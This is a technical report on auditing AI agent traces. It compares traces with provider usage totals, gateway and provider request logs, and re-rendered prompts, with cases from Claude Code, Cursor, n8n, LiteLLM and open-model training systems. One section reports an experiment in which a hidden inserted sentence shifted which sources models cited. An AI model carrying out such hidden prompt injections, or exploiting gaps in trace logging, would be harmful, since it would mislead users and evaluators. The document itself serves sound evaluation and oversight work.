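Sampling can leave a much larger share of the calls out of the trace. Weights & Biases explains that users can set Weave, its software for recording model calls, to trace only a fraction of them. At a setting of 10%, the token totals in the trace cover about a tenth of actual usage, so this setting is worth checking before anything else.

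Retries can leave a trace with more or fewer calls than the provider billed. According to tianpan.co, providers don't bill a request that fails before it reaches the server, but often bill one that times out after the server has processed the prompt. The post gives no source for this, though it is plausible. A harness that logs every attempt will include unbilled calls that never reached the server, while one that logs only successful attempts will omit billed calls that timed out.

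A gateway can add retries of its own. LiteLLM's *Spend Tracking* explains that LiteLLM records each attempt separately and can send a failed request to a different model. The checker should therefore compare the totals for each model as well as the overall sum. If the trace lists only one model but the provider's totals include tokens for another, the trace may be wrong about which model produced a response.

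A call that was logged but not billed may never have happened. The checker should look at the provider's token counts before concluding this, since the provider may have counted the call without charging for it. In the OpenAI forum thread *The issue where the token usage fees for GPT-4.1 Mini*, a user had been charged almost nothing for their calls. A reply suggested that the account might be receiving free daily tokens in return for sharing data with OpenAI.

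On a subscription plan, the customer pays a fixed price, so there may be no charge for individual calls to compare with the trace. Discounted calls do have a charge, but it can differ from the cost in the trace. Anthropic takes 50% off batch requests, which customers submit for later processing, so a trace cost calculated at the standard rate will be twice the actual cost even if every token count is correct.

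When the token counts themselves differ, the usage record may have been lost in transit. With streaming, the provider sends the response in pieces as the model generates it. One of OpenAI's interfaces sends the usage record in an extra final piece, and only if the harness requested it. An interrupted stream may end before this piece arrives. OpenAI warns that its absence doesn't mean the request used no tokens, so a harness should log the count as missing. If it logs zero, the total will be too low and the trace won't show why.

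The provider's total can also be wrong. In another forum thread, *Dashboard usage vs Prompt response usage not matching*, a user found that OpenAI's usage report showed zero cached tokens for a day when the responses had listed some. This is one user's observation, but it shows why a checker should keep the individual usage records instead of overwriting them with the provider's total.

Weights & Biases attributes any difference between Weave's token counts and the billing page to the provider, because Weave copies the counts from the provider's response. That is reasonable if Weave copies them correctly, but users have reported several cases of recording software copying counts incorrectly.

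### Claude Code's session files

The cases below are individual reports. They show how a trace's usage figures can go wrong but not how often this happens.

The largest discrepancy concerns Claude Code, which writes a log file for each session. gille-ai compared these files with the running totals in Claude Code's status bar on two days of ordinary use. The figures below are in thousands of tokens. The first four rows come from gille-ai's post, and the last is the sum of the three kinds of input.

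| Token class | Files, 20 Feb | Status bar, 20 Feb | Files, 24 Feb | Status bar, 24 Feb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 41 | 7,199 | 12 | 1,193 |
| Output | 184 | 3,208 | 69 | 748 |
| Cache reads | 104,353 | 114,799 | 74,255 | 67,711 |
| Cache writes | 3,171 | 2,718 | 2,818 | 2,004 |
| All input | 107,565 | 124,716 | 77,084 | 70,908 |

The status bar shows 174 times as much uncached input as the files on the first day and 102 times as much on the second. It also shows 17 and 11 times as much output. About 75% of the entries in the files record an input of 0 or 1. The post's author interprets these as placeholders that Claude Code writes when a response begins and never updates. Since the cache figures roughly match, the author concludes that the files and the status bar cover the same calls.

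*Track cost and usage*, a guide to Anthropic's library for building agents, supports part of this account. It describes the output count on each message as a placeholder from the start of the response, with the real count coming in a final result message. But it describes the input and cache counts as accurate once duplicates are removed. The guide covers the messages that the library passes to a program, not the files on disk, although both probably contain the same values.

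An input count of 0 or 1 can also be correct, because with caching, almost all of a prompt may be counted as cache reads and writes, as in Starace's logs. That would explain the low figures in the files but not the 7.2 million tokens in the status bar, so the cause of the input gap is still unknown.

The gap is also much smaller for total input, which is what someone checking prompts needs. The files' total is 14% below the status bar's on 20 February and 9% above it on 24 February. These differences aren't negligible, but the factor of 174 applies only to a small part of the input. The developer might have been able to tell from a bill which record was right, but used a subscription plan for these sessions. The four calls that matched the billing export exactly didn't go through Claude Code.

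The same request ID also appears 2 to 10 times in the files, and 51–55% of all entries are repeats, so adding up every line would give roughly twice the correct cache figures. Anthropic tells developers to count each message ID once, because a response with several tool calls produces several messages with the same usage data.

The developer filed a feature request with Anthropic about this, and the post reports no reply. As of mid-2026, Mercer's guide *Claude Code JSONL Logs* still advised users to treat these files as estimates and rely on Anthropic's console for billing.

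### Cost fields and session totals

Agent libraries often show a cost in dollars next to the token counts, and a reader can easily mistake it for a charge. Anthropic warns that the cost fields in its agent library are estimates, which the library calculates on the user's computer, normally from a price list included with the software. They can differ from the bill if prices change, the library doesn't recognise a model, or a billing rule is too complicated for it to apply. Anthropic tells developers not to charge customers based on these fields. In September 2025, its *SDK Cost Tracking* still called the total cost field "authoritative", so older tools may treat it as the amount billed.

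The token totals in the same library need care too:

- The field called `usage` leaves out subagents, while `modelUsage` includes them. A trace that keeps only `usage` will fall short of the provider's total whenever the agent delegates work.
- After a crash, the final result may show zero for every total. The checker can recover the main agent's input and cache tokens from earlier messages, but not the subagents' tokens.
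- When a program resumes a session, the new total includes the earlier spending. If the first result gives $1 and the next gives $3, the session cost $3, not $4. Before version 2.1.277 of Claude Code, a session resumed in this way started again from zero, and adding the results was correct.

To interpret an old trace, a checker therefore needs to know which version of the software wrote it.

### Parent and child spans

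Many recording systems store a run as a tree of spans, each of which describes one operation. A span for the whole agent contains smaller spans for its model calls and tool calls. If the agent's span also records the total tokens for its model calls, software that adds up all the spans counts those tokens twice. Vladimir's *When agent trace metrics lie* gives an example in which three model calls use 700, 400 and 1,200 tokens, a total of 2,300, but the software reports 4,600.

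Langfuse, a platform for storing traces, treated any span with a model name as a model call. Microsoft's Agent Framework put a model name on the span for the whole agent, so Langfuse inferred a token count for it, even though the framework had set an option not to capture usage there. The discussion of this case was still open when Vladimir wrote. Braintrust, another platform, fixed a similar fault in version 3.1.0.

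The OpenTelemetry and related OpenInference conventions don't specify whether a span's token count covers only that span or also the spans below it. The numbers don't always show which it is, either. If a parent span has a cost of $0.05 and its two children have costs of $0.02 and $0.03, the parent's cost may be the sum of theirs or the cost of a separate call made in the parent span.

A provider's total can resolve this ambiguity. In the 2,300-token example, a total of 2,300 would show that the parent's figure is a subtotal, and a total of 4,600 would suggest that the parent made calls of its own. Duplicate figures make a trace look as if it contains calls the provider never received, even when the logged prompts are correct, so the checker should rule them out before suspecting invented calls.

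### Cursor and n8n

In *Discrepancies between cursor-CLI `usage` and billing*, Mark_Lemay reported in mid-2026 that the command-line version of the coding agent Cursor gave different usage figures from Cursor's dashboard. One record showed 7 input tokens, 548 output tokens, 147,695 cache reads and 39,331 cache writes, and only the cache writes matched.

Someone apparently on Cursor's staff explained that the input figure covers only uncached tokens and that the full input was 187,033. They added that the command line reports a whole turn, whereas the dashboard has a row for each request. Mark_Lemay answered that the input, output and cache-read figures still differed, and the thread ends there.

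The reply explains the low input figure but probably not the rest. If the dashboard had split the turn into several rows, it would normally have split the cache writes too, but the user found that the cache writes always matched exactly. The explanation could still be right if all the cache writes came from one request.

Another thread on the same forum, *Cursor fails to parse tokens usage for most 3rd party APIs*, describes a clearer fault. Cursor failed to read valid usage data from two outside providers. One sent the data in the last piece of the response, and the other sent it in a separate piece. The person who replied confirmed that the data was valid and passed the examples on to Cursor's developers.

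The fourth case involves n8n, a tool for building automated workflows. In the forum thread *Token usage discrepancy in n8n editor vs Anthropic console logs*, OG1Kanobe describes an agent built to book calendar appointments. n8n's editor showed about 460 tokens for the first model call and 660 for the second, while Anthropic's console showed about 1,700 and 1,895. The only reply suggested that n8n processes the figures before displaying them.

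In the user's figures, the gap is about 1,240 tokens in the first call and 1,235 in the second. An error that grew with the length of the prompt would probably have changed more between the two calls, so the editor's count seems to have omitted something of fixed size. The definitions of the calendar tools are a likely candidate, since they accompany every call. If so, n8n sent the definitions correctly but didn't count them. This is still a guess, because the figures are approximate and cover only two calls.

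### Faults that totals cannot reveal

Usage totals contain no text, so they can't show whether the trace has the right prompts. In the invented run, the logged prompts of calls 3 and 4 are wrong, but the usage records for those calls are correct because the provider counted what it received. If the harness had made only the four logged calls, their records would add up to the provider's total, and someone who checked only the totals would approve a trace with two false prompts. The totals can show that a call is missing, but checking the logged prompts requires the residuals or a request log.

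Agreement between the records and the total also says nothing about whether the provider counts honestly, since an inflated count would appear in both.

Errors in opposite directcan cancel out in a period's totals. Suppose an evaluator runs the invented task twice under one key, and the harness fails to log the first call in one run but logs the first call twice in the other. Both first calls have the same 2,112-token prompt, so the day's request count and input tokens match the provider's totals even though both traces are wrong. This is most likely in evaluations, where many runs start with the same prompt. Using a separate key for each run would expose both errors.

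## Matching the trace to request logs kept outside the agent

A request log contains the text that usage totals and residuals lack. A checker can use it to see which lines the harness removed, which message it added, and what instructions the model received in a call missing from the trace. The checker can also find faults that don't change the length, such as two tool results in the wrong order.

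The drawback is that someone usually has to turn the log on before the run. For an older run, the request text is often gone, or the customer never had a copy.

### What the providers keep

The settings below come from the companies' documentation: AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses*, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and guides from OpenAI and Microsoft. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform are cloud services that offer models from several companies. Azure API Management is Microsoft's gateway service.

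| Service | Default | Large requests | Retention | Who can read the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | off | bodies over 100 KB go to separate files | until the customer deletes the logging configuration | the customer, in its own storage |
| Google Agent Platform | off | no record if request and response exceed 10 MB | as long as the customer keeps the table | the customer, in its own database |
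| OpenAI Responses API | on | long inputs come in several pages | at least 30 days | the customer, using the response's ID |
| Claude API | no stored prompts, except for certain models | – | 30 days for those models | not the customer |
| Azure API Management | off | 32 KB pieces, up to 2 MB per request | depends on the customer's log store | the customer, in Azure Monitor |

Bedrock's log comes closest to what a checker needs. Each entry has the request and response bodies, the token counts, a request ID and the caller's identity. Amazon fills in every field except a set of optional tags, which the caller can use to label each request with its run. Bodies over 100 KB, or roughly 25,000 tokens at about four characters per token, go into separate files, so the late prompts in a long run end up there. A harness is most likely to have trimmed these prompts, and a checker who reads only the main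 log will miss them. The log also covers only one of Bedrock's endpoints (the addresses that accept requests), and AWS warns that it doesn't capture calls through `bedrock-mantle`, another endpoint that offers some of the same interfaces.

Google's log covers Gemini and Claude models, and customers can choose to record only a fraction of requests. If they record 10%, a run of four calls has about a two-in-three chance of leaving no record. For some of Anthropic's most capable models, Google Cloud can also share a tamper-proof log of prompts and responses with Anthropic. This log would be stronger evidence than a table in the customer's database, but it goes to Anthropic's trust and safety team.

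OpenAI is the exception in storing readable requests by default, at least in its Responses API. OpenAI's *List input items* describes an endpoint that returns the messages, tool calls and tool outputs behind a given response. The endpoint returns compaction items encrypted, so a checker can see that a summary replaced the history but can't read the summary. Customers with a zero-data-retention agreement have no stored responses to retrieve. OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but it keeps them for its own enforcement.

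To use this endpoint, the checker needs the response's ID. Users in the forum thread *How can I get stored Logs via API?* asked for a way to list all stored responses, which they could do only for the older Chat Completions interface. If the IDs have to come from the trace, the checker can verify calls recorded there but can't find calls missing from it. OpenAI's dashboard has a logs page that may help. In *New "Chat Completions Logs" feature in API Platform*, a user hoped to use it to find where OpenAI's history of a conversation had diverged from their own.

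Anthropic offers direct users of the Claude API no equivalent to the request logging available through Bedrock and Google Cloud. Its *Compliance API* gives them a feed of account activity, but the feed excludes prompts and model responses. *Access the Compliance API* explains that Enterprise customers can retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions once their organisation's Primary Owner enables the Compliance API. The beta described in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* left out sessions that reach Claude through the Claude Platform, Bedrock or Google Cloud. Anyone who wants the text of ordinary Claude API calls therefore has to record it at a gateway, or call Claude through Bedrock or Google Cloud and turn on logging there.

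Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* describes a partial substitute that stores no text. If the harness opts in, Anthropic keeps hashes of each request. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and identical texts have identical hashes. Anthropic compares the hashes of consecutive requests and names the first part that changed: the model, the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message. If the trace shows messages only being added but Anthropic reports that an earlier message changed, the harness has edited something. OpenAI offers a similar comparison of two responses.

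This wouldn't catch the shortened tool result in the invented run. The harness shortened the result before first sending it to Anthropic, so it didn't change anything Anthropic had already received.

### Recording requests at a gateway

A gateway can record requests to any provider, and its operator chooses what to keep, but not every gateway stores the text of prompts and responses. According to the *Self-Managed Agent Telemetry Reference*, Redpanda's gateway records spending, tokens and latency by itself, but prompts, responses and tool calls appear only if the agent exports them.

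Other gateways store only the beginning of each request. Replying to a question from Sok (2025), a Microsoft moderator said that ordinary payload logging in Azure API Management stops at 8,192 bytes. That is about 2,050 tokens, slightly less than the first prompt of the invented run. A checker comparing this log with the trace would find the end of every prompt missing from the log, even though the model received it. Microsoft's separate setting for language-model messages has a much higher limit, shown in the table.

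A gateway also logs only the traffic sent through it. If a subagent contacts the provider directly through its own client, those calls will be missing from the log. The operator can prevent this by giving the provider's API key only to the gateway, so that calls by any other route fail.

Some gateways change the requests they forward. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes a fault in LiteLLM that affected Claude Code sessions on Bedrock in July 2026. Claude Code had started inserting system messages in the middle of conversations, and two releases of LiteLLM moved all of them into the system prompt at the top. The responses still looked correct, but customers noticed the fault because their cache hit rate fell from about 90% to 25–45% and their daily spending doubled or tripled.

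The total token count would hardly have changed, because the model received the same text in a different order. A gateway log of incoming requests would have matched Claude Code's record. A checker would have needed the outgoing requests or Bedrock's log to see the new order. A gateway that edits requests should therefore store each request both before and after editing.

### Comparing the two records

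The checker first pairs each call in the trace with a request in the log. The provider's request ID is the best key, if the harness saved it. A gateway may assign its own ID, so the checker should make sure both records use the same kind of ID.

Without IDs, the checker can match requests by time and content. The timestamps may record different moments, since Bedrock logs the time of the request and Google logs roughly the time of the response. A call that takes two minutes can therefore appear two minutes late in Google's log. To compare content, hashing each message separately works better than hashing the whole request, because a hash of the whole request won't match if the harness altered any part of it. The checker can then pair the requests that share the most messages within a few minutes of each other. If retries have identical content, only their order and times distinguish them.

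The checker then puts both records into one canonical form, so that differences in format don't look like differences in content. Requests usually travel as JSON, a text format made of named fields and lists. The main conversions are:

- Sort the named fields, but keep lists in their original order, because the order of messages matters.
- Remove whitespace between fields, but not inside a message. In a Python file, for example, the indentation is part of the program.
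- Replace each encoded image with a hash of the decoded file. The trace may hold a file name where the request holds a long string of letters.
- Join requests that the log has split into pieces, and fetch any bodies it stores elsewhere.

Converting to a canonical form can hide real differences. If the form puts all system messages first, the comparison will miss LiteLLM's fault. The order of named fields can matter too, since Anthropic lists inconsistently ordered tool definitions as a cause of cache misses. The checker should keep the original files and return to them when the canonical versions match but something else, such as the cache rate, looks wrong.

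The checker then compares the trace with the log on messages, tool definitions and parameters, such as the model name and output limit. Each request repeats the history, so one altered tool result will appear in every later request. To count it once, the checker can compare only the new items in each request, and separately check that the older items match the previous request.

Finally, the checker lists the calls that appear in only the trace or only the request log. The innocent causes are mostly the same as for mismatched usage totals, but a call found only in the trace may also have bypassed the gateway or fallen outside the log's sample or size limit.

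### The two faults in the invented run

Suppose a gateway recorded the outgoing requests of the invented run. The comparison might give this result:

| Request in the log | Call in the trace | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | none | a 500-token request for a session title |
| 3 | 2 | none |
| 4 | 3 | the 4,000-token tool result ends after 500 tokens |
| 5 | 4 | the same short result, and a 600-token user message that the trace lacks |

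The log confirms that the harness cut 3,500 tokens from the tool result, which the token counts only suggested, and it shows where the cut fell. If the cut removed the end of a test suite's output, where the only error message appeared, the model never saw the error, and a reader of the trace would have wrongly blamed the model for ignoring it.

The log shows that the tool result is still 500 tokens long, so the 600 extra tokens in call 4 are a new message rather than restored text. The log also shows what the message contained. A list of the project's formatting rules would probably be unimportant, but a hint about the failing test could invalidate the agent's score.

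Request 2 accounts for the extra call in the provider's total, and its text shows that the call was harmless.

The log doesn't show why the trace was wrong. The harness may have logged the tool result before a function shortened it, or someone may have edited the trace afterwards. To tell these apart, the checker needs the harness's code or a record of the prompt at an earlier stage.

### TRACE

Hagar built such a record into TRACE, a framework for testing how tools, instructions and stored memories affect an agent. TRACE runs on Pi, an open-source harness that lets extensions act at several points in a run, including before each model call and after Pi has assembled the request in the provider's format. TRACE's extension logs the complete context, the serialized request, tool definitions, tool calls and changes to files.

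Comparing the two records helps locate a fault. If the context contains a full tool result and the request contains only part of it, the error is in the code that converts one into the other. If both contain the shortened result, something cut it earlier.

TRACE also guards against text that the researcher didn't mean to include. Pi normally looks for instruction files and extensions on the computer where it runs. TRACE turns this search off and records what each session loaded. For each memory, it logs how the harness selected it, turned it into text and inserted it.

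Hagar's experiment shows that such short texts can change which sources a model cites. In 3,000 trials, six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections using fixed search results. In some trials, the harness inserted a hidden message before the question, such as a sentence saying that the user liked a certain publisher. That sentence increased the share of answers with the publisher among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. A sentence of about ten tokens could easily go unnoticed in a token count, but it is visible in the serialized request.

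TRACE's two records aren't independent, because one extension writes both from inside the harness. If a gateway rearranged the request later, as LiteLLM did, neither record would change. The framework also covers only agents that run in Pi. Hagar doesn't try to reproduce commercial harnesses such as Claude Code or Codex, so those need separate logs.

### Changes after the request reaches the provider

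Even a perfect request log can differ from what the model received. The provider may add text, which a token count can reveal, or remove text that the harness sent. For example, Anthropic can clear old tool results and reasoning from the context on its servers if the harness requests it. The request log then still contains tool results that the model didn't receive.

Anthropic can also drop blocks of the model's earlier reasoning if the history before them has changed. It reports this in the response field `input_transformations`, but only if the request includes a header that turns on the beta feature. A checker should log the whole response, not just its text.

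Some requests contain only part of the prompt. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Release notes* announced message threads, a beta feature that keeps a conversation on Anthropic's servers so each later request contains only new messages. A gateway records a series of short requests, which the checker has to join to recover the full prompt. If the gateway missed one, the checker can't get it from Anthropic later, because Anthropic holds threads only in memory and deletes them within an hour of their last use. OpenAI's stored conversations also leave the gateway with partial prompts, but OpenAI keeps the conversations until the customer deletes them.

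### When one program writes both logs

Two logs on different servers may come from the same program. Anthropic's library for building agents runs Claude Code as a separate process, and Claude Code can send telemetry to a collector, a server that receives monitoring data. If the customer opts in, the telemetry includes the content of prompts and tool results. Claude Code also writes the session files, so its telemetry is not an independent check on them. If it logged a tool result before shortening it, both records would contain the full result, and comparing them would not reveal the shortening.

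Differences between two such logs don't prove much either. Anthropic says that Claude Code by default drops telemetry without an error message when it can't reach the collector, and loses unsent data if someone kills the process. A call may therefore be missing from the telemetry only because its data was never exported.

The provider's token counts can expose the shared error. In the invented run, the provider counted 3,862 tokens for call 3 and 4,812 for call 4. The checker can compute a residual for each log as well as for the trace:

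| Record | Tokens in call 3 | Residual | Tokens in call 4 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 7,350 | −3,488 | 7,700 | −2,888 |
| Telemetry from the same program | 7,350 | −3,488 | 7,700 | −2,888 |
| Outgoing requests at the gateway | 3,850 | 12 | 4,800 | 12 |

The first two records agree with each other but not with the provider's token counts. The gateway's residual is the normal overhead of 12 tokens in both calls, which supports the gateway's version of the prompts. However, if the program had replaced the tool result with another text of the same length after logging it, all three residuals would be 12.

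A checker can test in advance whether a log is independent of the harness. One test is to send a request from a short script that uses the same key and route but bypasses the harness. The request should appear in a log kept by the provider or the gateway, but will not appear in one written by the harness's client library. Another test is to have the gateway add a marked sentence to a harmless request after the harness sends it. The sentence should appear in the provider's log but not in the harness's own logs. If every available log fails these tests, a change made after the library's logging point will go unnoticed if it keeps the request the same length.

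## Re-rendering the prompt from its template

A request log shows which messages reached the provider, but not the tokens that the chat template and tokenizer made from them. For an open model, whose template and tokenizer anyone can download, a checker can test this step as well. The checker applies both to the logged messages and compares the result with the token sequence that the model received. If *C*ₖ is the logged content of call *k*, including the tool definitions, and *p*ₖ is the token sequence that the model server stored for that call, the two should agree at every position:

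Tok(Template(*C*ₖ)) = *p*ₖ

Unlike a token count, this comparison detects changes that leave the prompt's length the same, and it shows where a fault begins. Suppose the invented run had used an open model on a server that stored its token sequences. For call 3, the rebuilt and stored prompts would match for about 3,850 tokens. The stored prompt would end there, and the rebuilt one would continue with the rest of the tool result.

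The stored tokens have to come from the server. If the harness tokenizes its own messages and logs the result, the rebuilt prompt will match the log even when the model received something else.

### Messages, text and tokens

Two prompts can match as lists of messages but differ as rendered text, or match as rendered text but differ as tokens.

| Level | What agrees | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
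| Messages | roles, contents and tool calls, in the same order | the text, if the template version or its settings differ |
| Text | every character after rendering | the tokens, because one text has several encodings |
| Tokens | every token ID, in the same order | nothing in the model's text input |

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two models for coding agents, contains an example of identical messages producing different prompts. The Laguna chat template has a setting that turns reasoning on or off. The template ends the prompt with a marker that opens a reasoning block when reasoning is on, and adds a marker that closes one when it is off. A trace that holds only the messages doesn't show which prompt the model received.

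The same text can also correspond to different tokens. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, give the example of "The" in Qwen2.5's vocabulary. The whole word is one token, but "T" and "he" are also tokens, so the model can generate the word as two tokens although the tokenizer always encodes it as one.

Two message lists can render to the same text even if they differ, because client software may add fields that no template uses. A checker who finds a difference can render both lists to see whether it would have reached the model.

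### What the checker needs

The check needs more than most traces contain:

- the token IDs of each prompt and response;
- the exact versions of the template and tokenizer;
- the tool definitions, which the template writes into the prompt;
- the template's settings, such as whether reasoning was on;
- the messages in the form in which the server rendered them.

The last item matters when a gateway translates requests. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for training models inside existing harnesses. Its gateway accepts requests in Anthropic, OpenAI and Google formats and converts them to one format before sending them to a local model. The template therefore renders the converted messages, and a checker who renders the harness's original messages may get different text.

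Polar's record of each call contains almost everything a checker needs to re-render the prompt. It includes the request and response messages, the prompt's token IDs, and the generated token IDs with their probabilities. The traces built from these records also have a field for tool definitions. The listed fields don't include the template version or its settings, so a checker would have to save those separately.

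A model's name may not be enough to identify its template. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system that never infers a model's family (a group of models with the same template and parsers) from the model files, so users must specify it. For an unlisted model, the system falls back to a generic method and warns that the tokens may differ from the template's normal output.

This check usually can't be done on closed models. As Xu and colleagues point out, a provider's interface may return text, tool calls or streamed pieces instead of token IDs. The provider may not publish its template either. The checker can then compare only lengths, for example with a token-counting endpoint.

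### Why the tokens can differ

Many servers receive the whole history as text and tokenize it again for every call. The checker does the same, so with the right template and settings, the rebuilt prompt should match the stored one exactly. Mismatches usually occur between a response as the model generated it and the copy of that response in the next prompt. In their work on Agent Lightning, He and colleagues observed three causes.

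**The template changes earlier text.** Rendering a whole conversation can give a different result from rendering its parts and joining them:

Template(*A* ‖ *B*) ≠ Template(*A*) ‖ Template(*B*)

Here ‖ means joining end to end. A template may insert a newline between two messages or, like Qwen's, remove an earlier reasoning marker.

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model trained to work in a Linux terminal, describes templates that delete any reasoning before the last user message. The harness sends every terminal output as a user message, so the deletion can happen at each step. A trace that keeps all the reasoning then accurately records what the model wrote, but it includes reasoning that was missing from the prompts for later calls. Checking whether the model still had its original plan in context requires rendering the prompt.

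The checker must therefore render the full message list for each call. Rendering only the new messages and adding them to the previous prompt would keep the deleted reasoning and produce a false alarm. Dong and Qin constructed six test cases, rendered each conversation with and without an extra turn, and compared the shared part. The text matched in only two cases. This shows that the problem isn't specific to one template rule, but it doesn't show how often templates cause trouble, because Dong and Qin chose the cases themselves.

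**Decoding and re-encoding changes the token boundaries.** In an example from He and colleagues, a model generates the word "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving". The server decodes them and returns the word as text. When the harness sends the text back, the tokenizer splits it into "hav" and "ing". With *a* for the tokens that the model generated:

Tok(Decode(*a*)) ≠ *a*

Both versions have two tokens, so a token count wouldn't reveal the change. The mismatch arises because the tokenizer always gives a text the same encoding, called canonical, while the model generates one token at a time and can produce any sequence to which it assigns nonzero probability.

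**Software rewrites the response.** When a parser repairs or reformats a tool call, the copy in the next prompt differs from the original in its text as well as its tokens. Dong and Qin sorted the fields or removed the spaces around separators in nine tool calls, and the text changed every time, as expected. Many programs make these same changes when they save a tool call.

Parsers can also lose text. Poolside found that a parser used by many open models assumed each piece of a streamed response contained one token. Some pieces contain several, for example when the server uses speculative decoding, which can produce more than one token per step. If such a piece crossed the end of a reasoning block, the parser dropped everything after the marker that ends the block, without an error message. The result looked as if the model had misused its markers. Poolside has contributed corrected parsers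 to vLLM, a widely used model server.

Rebuilding later prompts wouldn't reveal this loss. The harness never received the missing text, so the trace and the next prompt both lack it and still match. To find it, the checker has to decode the response tokens the server stored and compare them with the response in the trace.

### Poolside's check after every response

Poolside built a rendering check into the training of its Laguna models. During training, the model server receives and returns token IDs instead of text (token-in, token-out). This avoids the "having" problem, because the generated tokens never go through the tokenizer again. But the deployed model receives prompts from the production chat template, and these could differ slightly from the prompts in training. According to Poolside, a missing newline or a trailing space can noticeably worsen the model's performance.

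The training software therefore compares the two formats after every response:

1. It renders the whole conversation with the production template, using a special setting that inserts the model's raw output unchanged into the assistant messages.
2. It decodes the tokens stored so far in the run.
3. It asserts that the two texts are exactly the same.

The check runs at every step, so it can catch a template fault that appears only late in a conversation, such as the removal of earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives. An evaluator could run the same check on any open model, provided the server keeps its tokens.

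The check compares text, so it does not test token boundaries. It also skips the parser, because the special setting inserts the raw output directly, whereas in production the template has to reconstruct each assistant message from its parsed reasoning, answer and tool calls. Poolside says the check guarantees that the production template matches the behaviour seen in training. This seems right for the text around the model's output, but the check would not detect a parser that rewrote a tool call or dropped part of an answer.

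### Systems that keep the original tokens

Miles keeps the original tokens throughout a run. Its session server, which sits between the harness and the model, renders the harness's messages into tokens on the first call. After each response, it stores the prompt and generated tokens. On the next call, it reuses them and tokenizes only the new messages.

The model then receives its earlier word as the tokens "h" and "aving", as it generated them. A checker who rebuilds the prompt from text gets "hav" and "ing" and finds a mismatch, although the trace is correct. Before interpreting token differences, the checker should find out whether the server reuses tokens or re-encodes the history.

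Reusing tokens can also introduce a real error. The session server checks whether a message in the harness's history is the same as the one it stored, and RadixArk offers several rules for the comparison. The default rule compares the role, content, reasoning and tool calls. A looser rule ignores differences in how tool-call arguments are formatted. The loosest built-in rule compares only the role and the visible text, which is often empty when a response consists of a tool call, so two different tool calls can match.

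Under the loosest rule, the server could treat a response that reads a file and one that deletes it as the same message. It would then keep the stored version, and the model's next prompt could contain a call that the agent never made. RadixArk warns that this happens silently. Rendering the harness's messages would expose it, because the rebuilt prompt's tool call would differ from the one in the stored tokens.

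Miles tests a template when a developer adds support for a model family. One test checks that adding messages never changes the tokens of earlier ones. Another repeats this check with a live model, because a template can pass on its own and still fail once a real parser handles the output. These tests take less compute than Poolside's method of checking every step, but they can miss faults that depend on something the test conversations don't include.

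The system Yang and colleagues built for T1 aligns the tokens after the fact. Its harness stores each response as parsed text and renders the history again before every call. For each pair of consecutive calls, the system checks whether the next prompt begins with the previous prompt and response, token for token. If it doesn't, the system tries again after dropping up to 96 tokens of the prompt and up to 16 of the response, to allow for small differences in the template's text. If that also fails, it compares the decoded text of the response with the text at the matching place in the next prompt. Where the two match, it keeps the generated tokens for training and discards the re-encoded copy.

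This is a sensible way to prepare training data, but the result isn't an exact record of what the model received. Suppose the model generated "h" and "aving", and the next prompt contained "hav" and "ing". The model wrote its next response after reading "hav" and "ing", but the training data shows that response after "h" and "aving". Two other training systems, AReaL and verl Uni-Agent, have the same effect, according to He and colleagues, who call the result a stitched prompt. They list Polar among the systems that don't replace tokens this way. However, the method Xu and colleagues describe for merging calls also copies the generated tokens into the history, so it would have the same effect whenever the two encodings differ.

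A checker should compare the rebuilt prompt with the tokens stored for each call, not with a longer sequence assembled for training.

### How often re-encoding changes the tokens

Dong and Qin measured how often decoding a response to text and encoding it again changes its tokens. They tested four open models on adding three-digit numbers and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They ran GSM8K both with and without a chat template, and generated 2,048 responses for each model and setting. The table gives the percentage of responses that changed.

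| Model | Addition | GSM8K | GSM8K with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20 | 4.05 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Few tokens changed even where many responses did. An affected response had 2.6 differing tokens on average, and at most 0.08% of all generated tokens differed in any setting. The smallest model produced 193 of the 219 affected responses.

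These changes would hardly affect a comparison of token counts. The responses in the history of call 4 in the invented run total 450 tokens, so at a rate of 0.08%, fewer than one token would differ on average. Even a difference might not change the count, because 65 of the 274 that Dong and Qin found only moved a boundary, as in "having". In 201 cases, re-encoding merged tokens that the model had generated separately, and in 8 it split tokens.

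Agent runs probably contain more of these changes because they are longer. Dong and Qin limited responses to 24 tokens for addition and 200 for GSM8K, while Yang and colleagues estimate that a run with tens of tool calls generates roughly 10,000 tokens. If 0.08% of those tokens differed, a run would have about eight differing tokens, and most runs would have at least one. Only one of Qwen3-8B's 2,048 GSM8K responses changed, and at that rate perhaps one run in 40 would contain a change. These are rough extrapolations from arithmetic and word problems, and code or tool calls may behave differently because of their unusual spacing and symbols.

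Dong and Qin also examined boundaries between a model's text and a tool's output. They used the calculator annotations in GSM8K's reference solutions as stand-ins for tool calls and encoded the two sides of each boundary separately and together. The tokens differed at 19 of 8,564 boundaries. Each time, the tokenizer had merged an equals sign at the end of the model's text with a decimal point or minus sign at the start of the result. Such merges should be even rarer in agents whose template places special markers between messages, because the markers keep the two texts apart.

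The figures from real agent runs don't measure how often the copy of an output in the next prompt has different tokens from the ones generated. Yang and colleagues report a drift rate of 0.0000% over 1,402 training samples from T1, where the drift rate is the share of tokens used to update the model that differed from the generated ones. Their software always keeps the generated tokens, so a rate of zero only confirms that it works as designed.

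He and colleagues could join 36% of coding runs into one token sequence, but this doesn't give a retokenization rate either, because the paper doesn't separate retokenization from the other causes of splitting. The harness was mini-SWE-agent, which its developers describe as minimal, so subagents and summaries may have caused few of the splits. Even then, the figure would be a poor guide to how many tokens changed, because one changed token anywhere in a long run is enough to split it.
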